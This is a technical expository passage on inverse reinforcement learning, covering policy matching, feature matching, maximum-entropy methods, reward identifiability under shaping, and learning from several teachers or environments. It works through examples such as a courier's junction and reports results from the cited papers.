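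The Boltzmann policy's randomness makes the search possible because it lets the policy change gradually with the weights. So does $J(\theta)$, the policy's squared mismatch with the teacher, weighted as before by the teacher's time in each state. An optimal policy, by contrast, usually stays the same when the weights change slightly, and when it does change, it jumps to another action.

To reduce the mismatch, the learner needs to know how each action's probability responds to each weight:

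$$\frac{\partial \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta_k} = \beta\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\partial Q^*_\theta(s,a)}{\partial \theta_k} - \sum_b \pi_\theta(b \mid s)\frac{\partial Q^*_\theta(s,b)}{\partial \theta_k}\right).$$

Raising a weight makes an action more likely if it adds more to the value of that action than to the average action's.

The remaining unknown is the derivative of $Q^*_\theta$, which depends on the weights through an entire planning problem. Neu and Szepesvári prove that it satisfies a recursion of a familiar form:

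$$\frac{\partial Q^*_\theta(s,a)}{\partial \theta_k} = \phi_k(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, \frac{\partial Q^*_\theta(s',a^*)}{\partial \theta_k},$$

where $a^*$ is the best action in $s'$ under the current weights. This is the equation for the value of a fixed policy, with feature $k$ in place of the reward. The derivative is therefore the discounted total of feature $k$ that the agent will collect if it takes action $a$ now and acts optimally afterwards. With these totals the learner computes the gradient of $J$, takes a small step downhill and starts the next round.

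We can work through the courier's junction by hand. The features count deliveries and steps, so reward A has weights $(10, -1)$. The left road brings one delivery in 2 steps and the right road one delivery in 4, so $Q^*(\text{left}) = \theta_1 + 2\theta_2$ and $Q^*(\text{right}) = \theta_1 + 4\theta_2$. Suppose the courier goes left 88% of the time, as a soft-optimal courier with $\alpha = 1$ would, and the learner starts with both weights at zero and $\beta = 1$. The learner then goes left 50% of the time at first. Ignoring the factor for time spent at the junction, the gradient is 0 for the delivery weight and 0.76 for the step weight. A step of size 1 changes the weights to $(0, -0.76)$ and raises the learner's probability of going left to 82%. After a few more rounds, the step weight settles at about -1 and the learner goes left 88% of the time.

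The recursion fails where two optimal plans tie. Suppose the courier starts at a depot one step before the junction. With a negative step weight, the best plan from the depot takes 3 steps, and with a positive one it takes 5. At zero the plans tie, and the value has no single slope. Neu and Szepesvári prove that such points have measure zero, so weights drawn at random would almost never hit one. But the obvious starting point, with all weights at zero, does hit one in most tasks, because every plan then ties.

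*Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration* (2017) raises this gap as an objection to an earlier sub-gradient method. Li, Sui and Burdick (2017), in *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, close it by replacing the maximum in the equation for $Q^*$ with smooth approximations. The related *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) uses the soft action values throughout and maximises the log-probability of the teacher's recorded actions instead of minimising a squared difference. The squared difference in one state is at most 2, but the log-probability falls without limit as the learner's probability for a recorded action approaches zero.

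### Why many weights give the same policy

In the courier's example, the delivery weight never changed. Both roads end in one delivery, so its value cancels when the learner compares them, and every delivery weight gives the same policy. The learner matched her behaviour exactly with the weights $(0, -1)$, which describe someone who dislikes driving and places no value on delivering parcels.

This matters once the roadworks close the left road. The weights $(0, -1)$ give a total of -2 for the two steps to the barrier and -4 for the four steps to the customer, so the learner heads for the barrier, with a regret of 8. Any delivery weight above 2 would have sent it to the customer. If the engineer had happened to start the search at 3 instead of 0, the weight would have stayed at 3 and the learner would still have delivered when the left road closed.

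The scale of the weights is also uncertain for some teachers. If a courier goes left 88% of the time, the step weight must be -1, given $\beta = 1$. If she always goes left, more negative weights always fit slightly better, but no finite weight fits perfectly. A step weight of -2 gives going left a probability of 98%, and -5 gives it more than 99.99%. The size of the final weight then depends on when the search stops.

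Redundant weights also make the search harder. If each step of the courier's trip is a kilometre and the engineer records it in metres, the step feature becomes 1,000 times larger and the right weight 1,000 times smaller. But the gradient grows by a factor of 1,000, so a step size that worked well for kilometres now makes updates a million times too large.

Neu and Szepesvári address this with natural gradients, a technique due to Amari. An ordinary gradient gives the direction in which the loss falls fastest for a given change in the weights. A natural gradient does the same for a given change in the policy. If $h(\theta) = \pi_\theta$ is the map from weights to policies and $h'(\theta)$ is its matrix of derivatives, the update becomes

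$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha_t\, G_\theta^{\dagger}\, \nabla J(\theta), \qquad G_\theta = h'(\theta)^T h'(\theta),$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the step size and the dagger marks the Moore-Penrose inverse, a generalised inverse that exists even when some directions have no effect on the policy. Switching from kilometres to metres multiplies the step feature's entry in $G_\theta$ by a million, and the inverse cancels the overshoot. With infinitely small steps, the sequence of policies is the same for any two parameterisations that a smooth, invertible map connects.

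The entries for the courier's delivery weight in $G_\theta$ are all zero, so a natural gradient, like a plain one, leaves the weight at its starting value. Natural gradients keep the redundancy from disturbing the search for a policy, but they do not help decide which of the equivalent rewards the teacher had in mind.

### Matching feature totals instead

Abbeel and Ng had proposed a less demanding kind of match in 2004. They too assume a reward that is linear in known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, and compare policies by their feature expectations, the discounted feature totals they collect on average:

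$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right].$$

The weights are the same at every step, so one can take them outside the sum:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t)\right] = w \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

If the learner's feature expectations equal the teacher's, $\mu(\pi) = \mu(\pi_E)$, the two policies have the same return for all reward weights $w$. The learner therefore matches the teacher's return under the teacher's weights without having to identify them. This holds even if the teacher is not optimal.

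An exact match is too much to ask of a finite recording, so Abbeel and Ng also bound the damage from an approximate one. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi_E)| = |w\cdot(\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E))| \le \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\|_2.$$

They assume that each feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1. The length $\|w\|_2$ is therefore at most 1, so a learner whose feature expectations are within $\epsilon$ of the teacher's loses at most $\epsilon$ of return. The lecturer at McGill University gives a version that allows weights of up to 1 each and requires the absolute differences between the feature totals to sum to at most $\epsilon$.

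Their algorithm builds a collection of policies in rounds, as Ng and Russell's does for recorded runs. In each round it tries only weights with a length of at most 1, and it stops when no such weights give the teacher a return more than $\epsilon$ higher than that of every policy in the collection. At least one policy in the collection then comes within $\epsilon$ of the teacher's return, whatever the teacher's real weights are.

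The designer can pick a policy by inspection, or let the learner pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities chosen so that the average feature totals match the teacher's. This random choice can make the learner behave quite unlike the teacher. If the only feature is the lane number, a learner that drives half its trips in lane 1 and half in lane 3 has the same average as a teacher who always drives in lane 2.

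The intermediate weights separate the teacher from the policies found so far, and Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* treats them as a classifier that tells the teacher from the learner. Abbeel and Ng say explicitly that these weights are not estimates of the teacher's reward. Gleave and Toyer add that many different weights produce policies with the same feature expectations.

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that different policies can also share the same feature expectations. Suppose the courier can reach her customer in two steps by either a riverside road or a market road. She always takes the riverside road, and the learner always takes the market road. Their policies disagree completely at the junction, but both make one delivery in two steps, so their returns are equal under any weights on deliveries and steps. If she likes the river,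 the features omit part of her reward, and the guarantee no longer covers it. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss then grows at most in proportion to the largest error in describing the reward with those features.

The main experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 blocks with one feature each. About a tenth of the blocks carried a reward. The learner approached the teacher's return after a few demonstrations, far fewer than three simpler methods that copied actions needed. One of these methods repeated the teacher's action in any state it had seen before and acted randomly elsewhere.

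The theoretical bound requires much more data. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. For 64 features, the bound requires about 100,000 demonstrations to come within 10 of the teacher's return with 95% confidence.

Abbeel and Ng also taught a simulated car five driving styles, each from a two-minute demonstration by one of the two researchers. One style was to drive on the right-hand verge and return to the road only to hit cars in the right lane. The teacher spent 71% of the time on the verge, and the learner 73%. Yet the weights behind the learner's policy were 0.0564 for the verge and 0.0590 for the right lane, so the lane scored slightly higher on these two features alone. Nine other features, for the distance to the nearest car, may explain why the learner still spent most of its time on the verge, but the paper omits their weights for space.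 Abbeel and Ng had no written-down true reward for any of the styles, so they could not measure regret or the accuracy of the weights.

### The grid and the lake

Neu and Szepesvári compared their method with Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm in a 10-by-10 grid. The agent could move in four directions, and 70% of its moves succeeded. The reward was a weighted sum of 5 more or less random features, with the true weights drawn uniformly between -1 and 1. The learner was given 10 runs of 100 steps by an optimal teacher and had 100 rounds to find a reward.

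They tried their method with plain gradients, natural gradients, and RPROP, a standard procedure that adapts the size of each step during the search. They then computed the optimal policy for the recovered reward and used the squared loss to measure the mismatch between that policy and the teacher's.

| Features given to the learner | Natural gradients | RPROP | Plain gradients | Max-margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
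| Original | 0.0051 | 0.0130 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| Linearly transformed | 0 | 0.0110 | 0.0256 | 0.0702 |
| Perturbed | 0.0163 | 0.0197 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

In the second row, a random matrix mixed the features. The true reward was still a weighted sum of the new features, but with different weights. In the third row, each feature included random noise of up to half its maximum value, so in general no weights could reproduce the true reward. This is closer to practice, where the right choice of features is still generally unknown, according to *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024).

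When two policies each pick one action per state, every state where they disagree adds twice that state's share of the teacher's time to the error. An error of 0.2473 therefore means that the max-margin learner chose differently from the teacher in states that took up about 12% of the teacher's time. That share is about 7% for plain gradients and about 1% or less for RPROP and natural gradients.

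The errors vary widely around their means. With perturbed features, the deviation is 0.3428 for plain gradients and 0.3007 for max-margin, larger than the mean in both cases, so the ranking of those two methods is uncertain. RPROP and natural gradients are too close to rank. A method unaffected by linear transformations should do equally well in the first two rows, but the error for natural gradients went from 0.0051 to exactly 0. That change probably reflects different random draws or the limits of a finite search, so differences of this size elsewhere in the table deserve little weight.

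With few samples, plain gradients did best on the original features. With more data, natural gradients overtook them, and max-margin nearly caught up.

The score favours the gradient methods because they minimise a smoothed version of the same mismatch. Max-margin fits only five feature totals, which a policy can match while taking different actions from the teacher, as on the riverside and market roads. So the table does not show that the max-margin learner earned less reward. The comparison favoured max-margin in one respect, because Neu and Szepesvári counted its best policy from all 100 rounds.

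The other test is a sailing problem, in which a boat crosses a grid of waypoints as quickly as possible while the wind changes. At each waypoint the sailor picks one of eight directions, and the time a leg takes depends on its angle to the wind. On a small lake of 4 by 4 waypoints, Neu and Szepesvári measured the share of states in which the learner's action differed from the optimal one. Over five runs, natural gradients produced clearly fewer wrong actions than max-margin.

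Neither set of results shows how close the recovered weights came to the true ones. In the grid with perturbed features, this comparison would mean little, because the true reward is no longer a combination of the features. On the lake, the true weights were $(-1, -2, -3, -4, -100000, -3)$, where -100,000 is the penalty for sailing straight into the wind. A penalty of -1,000 would very likely rule out the same moves on a lake this small, so the teacher's choices give little evidence of which penalty is the true one. The experiments show that tuning a reward is a good way to recover a policy, but not whether the recovered reward would be useful on another lake.

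### What happens when the units are wrong

Neu and Szepesvári developed their method because of a weakness they saw in feature matching, its dependence on the scale of the features. Their example has two features. The teacher's totals are $(0, \phi_{E,2})$ and the learner's are $(-\epsilon, \phi_{E,2})$, so the distance between them is exactly $\epsilon$. (The paper prints 0 for the learner's second total, which does not fit the formula it derives.) The teacher's actual reward gives both features equal weight, but only after multiplying them by scale factors $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ that the algorithm does not have. The ratio of the learner's return to the teacher's is then

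$$\frac{\lambda_2\phi_{E,2} - \lambda_1\epsilon}{\lambda_2\phi_{E,2}} = 1 - \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}\,\frac{\epsilon}{\phi_{E,2}}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\phi_{E,2} = 1$ and $\lambda_1/\lambda_2 = 1000$, the ratio is -9, so a learner whose feature totals almost match the teacher's gets a large negative return.

A driving example works without negative feature totals. Suppose the reward is 1 for each unit of time in the right lane and -1,000 for each collision. The teacher's discounted totals are 1 for time in the right lane and 0 for collisions, and the learner's are 1 and 0.01. The distance between their feature expectations is again 0.01, but the teacher's return is 1 and the learner's is -9.

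The example is consistent with Abbeel and Ng's theorem, which applies only if the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1. In the driver's case they add up to 1,001. Dividing the whole reward by 1,001 satisfies the condition and brings the learner's loss to just under 0.01, within the theorem's limit, but it also shrinks the teacher's return to about 0.001. Because the theorem limits the loss in absolute terms, its guarantee is of little use when the teacher's return is even smaller than the permitted loss. To know which $\epsilon$ is small enough, the engineer would need some idea of how important each feature is to the teacher, which the method was meant to avoid having to specify.

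Neu and Szepesvári argue in the parser paper that policy matching avoids dependence on units because it measures distances between probabilities, which have none. They are right about the fitting, but a small policy mismatch can still produce a large loss when a mistake is rare but severe. When the right-hand road ended in a crash worth -1,000, a learner that took it one time in ten lost about 100 in return on average, although its squared mismatch was only 0.01.

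The parser experiments give some idea of how much scaling matters in practice. A parser splits a sentence into nested phrases, and Neu and Szepesvári treat this as a decision problem. The state is a partly built tree, an action applies a grammar rule to an unfinished phrase, and the reward is the rule's score. The teacher is the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, a collection of correctly parsed sentences.

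In parsing, policy matching, a maximum-entropy method and a later margin method did significantly better than the other three algorithms, including Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, a simpler variant of max-margin. Projection fell behind even though parsing features are naturally binary, which should make differences in scale less of a problem. But the comparison left out projection's final step of mixing several policies, because a parser should always return the same tree for the same sentence.

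The same experiments show that a small difference between methods on one test set may not be reliable. On a single held-out set of sentences, policy matching reduced the error by 26.46% and maximum entropy by 20.73%. When Neu and Szepesvári repeated the comparison with cross-validation, which holds out a different set of sentences in each round, they found no statistically significant difference between the two.

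### States missing from the recording

The policy-matching loss includes only states that appear in the recording. In other states, the learner chooses actions by planning alone, so the quality of those actions depends on the reward it fitted to the recorded states.

Suppose the courier's town has a second junction that she never passes during the recording. One road from it reaches a customer in 4 steps, and the other ends at a wall after 2. With the weights it learned from the first junction, $(0, -1)$, the learner would drive to the wall 88% of the time, but its measured mismatch is still zero because the recording doesn't include the second junction.

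At the second junction, which the recording did not cover, the two roads differ in value by $\theta_1 + 2\theta_2$. Under her true weights this equals 8, and she takes the road to the customer 99.97% of the time. If the recording had included this junction, matching her probabilities at both junctions would have required $\theta_2 = -1$ and $\theta_1 = 10$, which is exactly reward A. In practice the estimate would have been rough, because it takes thousands of visits to tell 99.97% from 99.9%. But even a handful of visits would have ruled out a delivery weight of zero.

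Missing states also make the search harder. Neu and Szepesvári note that the optimisation is convex, meaning that every local minimum is also a global one, only if the teacher visits every state and always takes the same action in each. Otherwise, a gradient method can get stuck at weights that no small change improves, even though better ones exist further away. Arora and Doshi conclude that policy matching is particularly sensitive to gaps in the demonstrations, whereas the number of demonstrations required for feature matching depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

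The grid experiment could not detect errors in states missing from the data, because its score weights states the same way the loss does. The sailing experiment weights every state equally, so a learner that matched the teacher only along the recorded routes would have scored badly.

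## A teacher who acts with some randomness, watched in one environment and in several

The mouse in the corridor always ran right, but most real teachers vary their actions. Suppose a teacher in state A chooses "go" 88% of the time and "stay" 12%. An optimal agent mixes two actions only if they have exactly equal value, so a learner who assumes strict optimality has to treat the 88-12 split as a tie. The learner would treat a 60-40 split the same way, and so would learn nothing from the proportions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that under this assumption an observer learns only that the observed actions have the highest value.

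A soft-optimal teacher reveals more. Dividing the soft-optimal probabilities of two actions and taking logarithms gives

$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) - Q^{\text{soft}}(s,b) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)},$$

where $\alpha$ is again the weight on randomness. With $\alpha = 1$, the 88-12 split means that going is worth 1.99 more than staying, while a 60-40 split would mean 0.41. Such a teacher also tries every action sooner or later. If every state can be reached from every other, one long recording therefore contains each state-action pair many times, and the observer can estimate both the policy and the transitions by counting.

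These numbers are differences in action value, which combines immediate and later rewards, so the learner still has to separate the two.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The best-known methods for such a teacher go back to work by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008. They start from Abbeel and Ng's matching of feature totals, which usually leaves many policies to choose from. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning picks the most random behaviour that matches. With $\alpha = 1$, this leads to a formula for the probability of a whole run $\xi$,

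$$P(\xi) = \frac{\mu_0(s_0)}{Z}\prod_t \tau(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\; \exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Without chance in the transitions, a run from the same start with 1 more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely.

The formula gives odd results when outcomes depend on chance. If a lottery ticket wins 10 units of reward one time in 1,000, the exponential multiplies the odds of winning by about 22,000, so the formula implies that about 96% of the people who buy a ticket win. Ziebart's 2010 version avoids this by measuring only the randomness of each action given what the teacher knew at the time. Maximising this quantity, called causal entropy, together with reward gives the soft-optimal policy.

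The learner chooses the reward that minimises the teacher's apparent shortfall, which is the highest attainable sum of reward and randomness bonus minus what the teacher's recorded actions earned. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the slope of the shortfall in each weight is the learner's total for that feature minus the teacher's. Each of the courier's trips ends in one delivery, so the slope in her delivery weight is zero, and maximum entropy leaves that weight as uncertain as policy matching did.

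### Every reward that fits

Cao and colleagues work out exactly how much uncertainty remains. Let $V(s) = \alpha\log\sum_a \exp(Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha)$ be the value of a state to the soft-optimal teacher, including the randomness bonus. The soft-optimal policy is then $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big((Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V(s))/\alpha\big)$. Taking logarithms and writing out $Q^{\text{soft}}$ gives

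$$\alpha\log\pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s),$$

where the expectation is over the next state $s'$. Every reward that fits the policy must therefore have the form

$$r(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

for some function $v$ of the state.

The converse also holds, for any $v$ at all. Suppose we choose $v$ freely, define $r$ by this formula, and try $v$ as the value function. The action value is then $\alpha\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$, and putting it into the definition of $V$ gives

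$$\alpha\log\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\exp\big(v(s)/\alpha\big) = v(s),$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. So $v$ satisfies the recursion for soft values. With $\gamma$ below 1 the recursion has only one solution, which means that $v$ really is the value function and $\pi$ the soft-optimal policy.

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. This leaves $n$ unknowns, which are the values $v(s)$.

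The formula closely resembles the one Xu and colleagues gave for a deterministic teacher, in which every action the teacher avoids carries an unknown penalty $\zeta(s,a)$. Here the penalty is $-\alpha\log\pi(a \mid s)$, which the observer can measure, so the teacher's randomness removes one of the two sources of ambiguity. It also fixes the scale of the reward, but only if the observer knows $\alpha$, because doubling both the rewards and $\alpha$ would leave the teacher's behavior unchanged.

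The other source of ambiguity is potential shaping (with $\Phi = -v$), which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. For a soft-optimal teacher in one fixed environment, with rewards that depend on state and action, shaping accounts for all the ambiguity.

Setting $v$ to zero gives $r = \alpha\log\pi$, so the logarithm of the policy, scaled by $\alpha$, is a valid reward. For the teacher in state A, this reward is -0.13 for going and -2.12 for staying. It is the soft counterpart of the copying reward, and it also contains no information beyond the policy.

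### When cloning and inverse reinforcement learning coincide

If the log of a policy is a reward, fitting a policy may be the same as fitting a reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two are equivalent under certain conditions.

Consider a task with a fixed starting state, a fixed number of steps, no discounting and no chance in the transitions. If we add up the reward formula along a recorded run, the $v(s_{t+1})$ subtracted at one step comes back at the next, and only the starting value remains:

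$$\alpha\sum_t \log\pi(a_t \mid s_t) = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - v(s_1).$$

The left side is $\alpha$ times the log-probability of the teacher's actions, which likelihood-based cloning maximises. The right side is the reward the teacher collected minus the best attainable value, so it is the negative of the shortfall that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning minimises. The two methods therefore have the same solutions.

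Cao and colleagues interpret the exponential formula for runs as a tacit assumption that the teacher is short-sighted. That seems too strong for tasks of this kind, because with $\alpha = 1$, taking exponentials of both sides of the equation for the sum gives the same formula for a soft-optimal teacher who plans all the way to the end.

When transitions involve chance, each step adds a luck term, which is the value of the state the teacher reached minus the value expected beforehand. Luck averages out over all possible runs, so with unlimited data (the population level) the two methods still give the same answer. It usually doesn't average out in ten recorded runs, so the answers can differ. The shortfall stays convex, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the extra term also makes the likelihood harder to maximise over rewards, because that problem is no longer convex in general.

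This equivalence compares policies that come from the same set of rewards. A further result starts from any set of policies with bounded log-probabilities. Cloning over these policies is equivalent to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning over the rewards $\alpha\log\pi$, for finite data as well, and even with chance in the transitions. All values are zero under such rewards, so there is no luck term. (The same reasoning lets one read a language model's token probabilities as rewards.)

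If the reward model is flexible enough to represent any log-policy, an engineer should therefore expect to get the cloned policy back. Access to the environment does not help in that case. Restricting the reward, for example to a weighted sum of a few features, can help.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also study rewards that are weighted sums of features. Even the best available reward may leave a gap between the teacher's distribution over runs and the learner's. They show that the excess over this gap shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations, whereas earlier bounds for inverse reinforcement learning gave $1/\sqrt{n}$. Halving the excess therefore takes about twice as many demonstrations instead of four times as many. Cloning already had a $1/n$ guarantee for a related measure.

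The squared error in the weights shrinks at the same rate, but the researchers scale each direction of error by its effect on the policy. An error in the courier's delivery weight has no effect on her policy, so it would count as zero however large it was. The measured error can therefore shrink quickly without anyone learning whether she cares about deliveries.

### Going and staying

A complete version of the example shows what the remaining ambiguity can do. Let $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. In state A, "go" leads to B and "stay" leads back to A. In B the teacher can only wait. Subtracting the reward formula for staying from the one for going gives

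$$r(A,\text{go}) - r(A,\text{stay}) = \log\frac{0.88}{0.12} - 0.9\,\big(v(B) - v(A)\big) = 1.99 - 0.9\,\big(v(B) - v(A)\big).$$

If A and B are worth the same, the entire 1.99 is immediate reward, and the teacher enjoys the journey. If B is worth 2.21 more than A, the difference in immediate reward is 0, and the teacher only wants to be in B. We call these the journey reward and the destination reward. Setting the reward for staying to 0 determines the other entries.

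| | Journey reward | Destination reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Go | 1.99 | 0 |
| Wait in B, per step | 2.12 | 2.34 |
| Share of "go", original map | 88% | 88% |
| Share of "go" when it leads back to A | 88% | 50% |
| Share of "go", original map, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 88% | 73% |

No amount of data from the original map can separate the two rewards. If "go" is changed so that it returns to A, both actions lead to the same place and only the immediate rewards matter. A teacher who enjoys the journey still goes 88% of the time, while one who wants to be in B has no reason to prefer either action. With other choices of $v$, the share of the time a teacher goes can be anything between 0% and 100%.

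Shaping does harm here because the formula stores the reward by state and action. The journey and destination rewards differ by a term containing $0.9\,v(B)$, which balances the value of arriving in B. After the rewiring, the reward for going still includes that term, although going no longer leads to B.

The regret from training on the wrong reward depends on which reward the teacher intended. If the teacher intended the destination reward, every policy earns zero from A on the rewired map, so an agent trained on the journey reward has no regret even though it behaves differently. If the teacher intended the journey reward, an agent trained on the destination reward goes only half the time, and its regret is about 10, compared with about 2.4 for the teacher.

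### Four sources for the missing equation

Here the observer is missing one number, $v(B) - v(A)$. In general, $n - 1$ such differences are missing, because adding the same constant to every reward is harmless.

One source is a deadline, because on the last step there is no future to plan for and the action frequencies reveal the immediate rewards directly. In the example, a teacher who still goes 88% of the time on the last step enjoys the journey. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and colleagues on deterministic environments, give conditions under which a deadline identifies a reward that does not change over time. In a deterministic environment, a deadline is enough if the starting state has an action that stays put, every other state is at most $d$ steps away, and the task lasts at least $d+1$ steps. Two steps would be enough in the example. However, the observer needs to know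 the policy at each time step separately, which takes many runs.

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can also supply the missing information. Going and staying must then have the same reward in A, so the destination reward can be worked out. But if the teacher actually enjoyed the journey, we would misunderstand them, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake.

The other two sources are a teacher with the same reward but a different discount factor, and one who faces different transitions. If the teachers' policies are $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, both versions of the formula must give the same reward:

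$$\alpha\log\pi_1(a \mid s) + v_1(s) - \gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')] = \alpha\log\pi_2(a \mid s) + v_2(s) - \gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')].$$

There is one equation for each state and action, and the unknowns are the $2|\mathcal{S}|$ values of $v_1$ and $v_2$. Cao and colleagues prove that sufficiently different teachers determine the reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. With $P_a^1$ and $P_a^2$ as the two transition matrices for action $a$, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

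$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2|\mathcal{S}| - 1.$$

The rank is the number of independent equations. The example requires 3, and both the rewired map and a teacher with $\gamma = 0.5$ provide them.

### What several teachers can and cannot settle

Rolland and colleagues ran the test on several kinds of environment, giving the learner the teachers' exact policies. With 18 states, 5 actions and random transitions, all 100 trials had the required rank of 35. In a grid of 100 cells, where one teacher's moves were random 40% of the time and another's 20%, the learner recovered the reward up to a constant. It also succeeded with two teachers in the same grid who had different discount factors.

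Some ambiguity remains no matter how many teachers are observed. Suppose the state includes something the agent can't influence, such as the weather. A bonus for sunny days doesn't change anyone's choices, because no action affects the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that such exogenous variables always make the reward unidentifiable. These variables are common in economics, where firms face demand and prices they don't control.

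The learner may still be able to act well. A recovered reward is good enough for a new environment if watching another teacher there would not rule out any more rewards. Rolland and colleagues express this as a second rank condition. The condition is also necessary, because if it fails, some reward that fits all the known teachers leads to a suboptimal policy in the new environment. In a 400-state grid with wind, they found that teachers after the fourth added no information about the reward. The recovered reward was wrong, but an agent trained on it behaved optimally under a wind pattern it had not seen.

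The financial example is a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. Observing two firms with different volatility gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed. The rewards that fitted were still enough to predict a firm's behaviour at a volatility of 0.6, far above the 0.02 and 0.04 of the observed firms. When the researchers restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the learner could identify it exactly. As with rewards that depend only on the state, this result depends on the restriction being correct.

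### Environments that barely differ

An exact rank condition is a poor guide when the policies are only estimates. If the go/stay observer adds a teacher whose discount factor is 0.89 instead of 0.9, the rank condition holds, but that teacher would go 88.0% of the time under the journey reward and 87.7% under the destination reward. Telling the two rewards apart by two standard errors would take roughly 60,000 observed choices. If the added teacher's discount factor were 0.5, about 20 would be enough.

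Cao and colleagues had already warned that errors in the estimated policies could be amplified in this way. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) constructs a severe case with two states, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. Actions have no effect in one training environment and almost none in the other, so both teachers act nearly at random. Their behaviour fits the negative of the true reward almost as well as the true reward itself, even though the rank condition holds.

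In a third environment, the good state is permanent and an agent in the bad state can choose to move there. An agent with the true reward does so 79% of the time on each step, and an agent with the negated reward 4%. The negated reward costs about 4.81 out of an attainable 16.2, including the randomness bonus. (The paper's definition of this environment prints state 1 where the figure of 4.81 requires state 0.)

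Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with principal angles. Each environment has its own set of shaping terms, which form a subspace of the space of rewards. The rank condition depends on whether two such subspaces share anything besides the constants. Principal angles measure how close they are to sharing more than that. If two teachers' environments are different enough by this measure, and the recovered reward explains both teachers well enough, the loss stays below a chosen limit under any transitions. With one teacher, the guarantee covers only small changes to the original environment.

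They also give an algorithm that, with high probability, finds a reward under which all $K$ teachers are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal. It takes on the order of $K^2/\hat\varepsilon^2$ steps. A smaller angle requires a smaller $\hat\varepsilon$, so learning from nearly identical environments takes many steps.

### Choosing where to watch

If the environments matter this much, the learner should choose them carefully. Amin and Singh did so for a strictly optimal teacher whose full policy the learner sees. Villin and colleagues address the harder case of a soft-optimal teacher, where the learner sees only recorded runs and chooses from a fixed list of environments.

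Their algorithm first requests demonstrations from each environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. For each environment, it then calculates how much the teacher's policy would change if the reward weights moved in each direction. A direction that has no effect on the policy can't be learned in that environment. The algorithm requests the next demonstration from the environment that should reveal the most about the directions that are still uncertain.

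Villin and colleagues prove that the worst loss over the listed environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of recorded runs. After the initial phase, the length of the list does not affect this rate. For an environment outside the list, the bound includes an extra term for reward directions that none of the listed environments reveal, and more recorded runs cannot reduce that term.

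Each learner received 100 runs from a simulated teacher in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The researchers then measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. In one type of training list, all pairs of environments differed by a similar amount, and in the other the differences were uneven. The table shows the losses multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
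|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Turns first, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environments in turn throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Variety helped far more than active choice when the environments were evenly different. Active choice helped mainly in the uneven lists, where taking turns used demonstrations on environments that added little. The best method in both columns skipped the initial phase that the proof requires, which suggests that the theory is too conservative.

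The last two rows are evidence against the usual argument for learning a reward. With demonstrations from a single environment, a cloned policy did better in new environments than an agent that inferred a reward and planned with it. The inferred reward was a guess in the directions the demonstrations did not identify, and the agent relied on those guesses when it planned.

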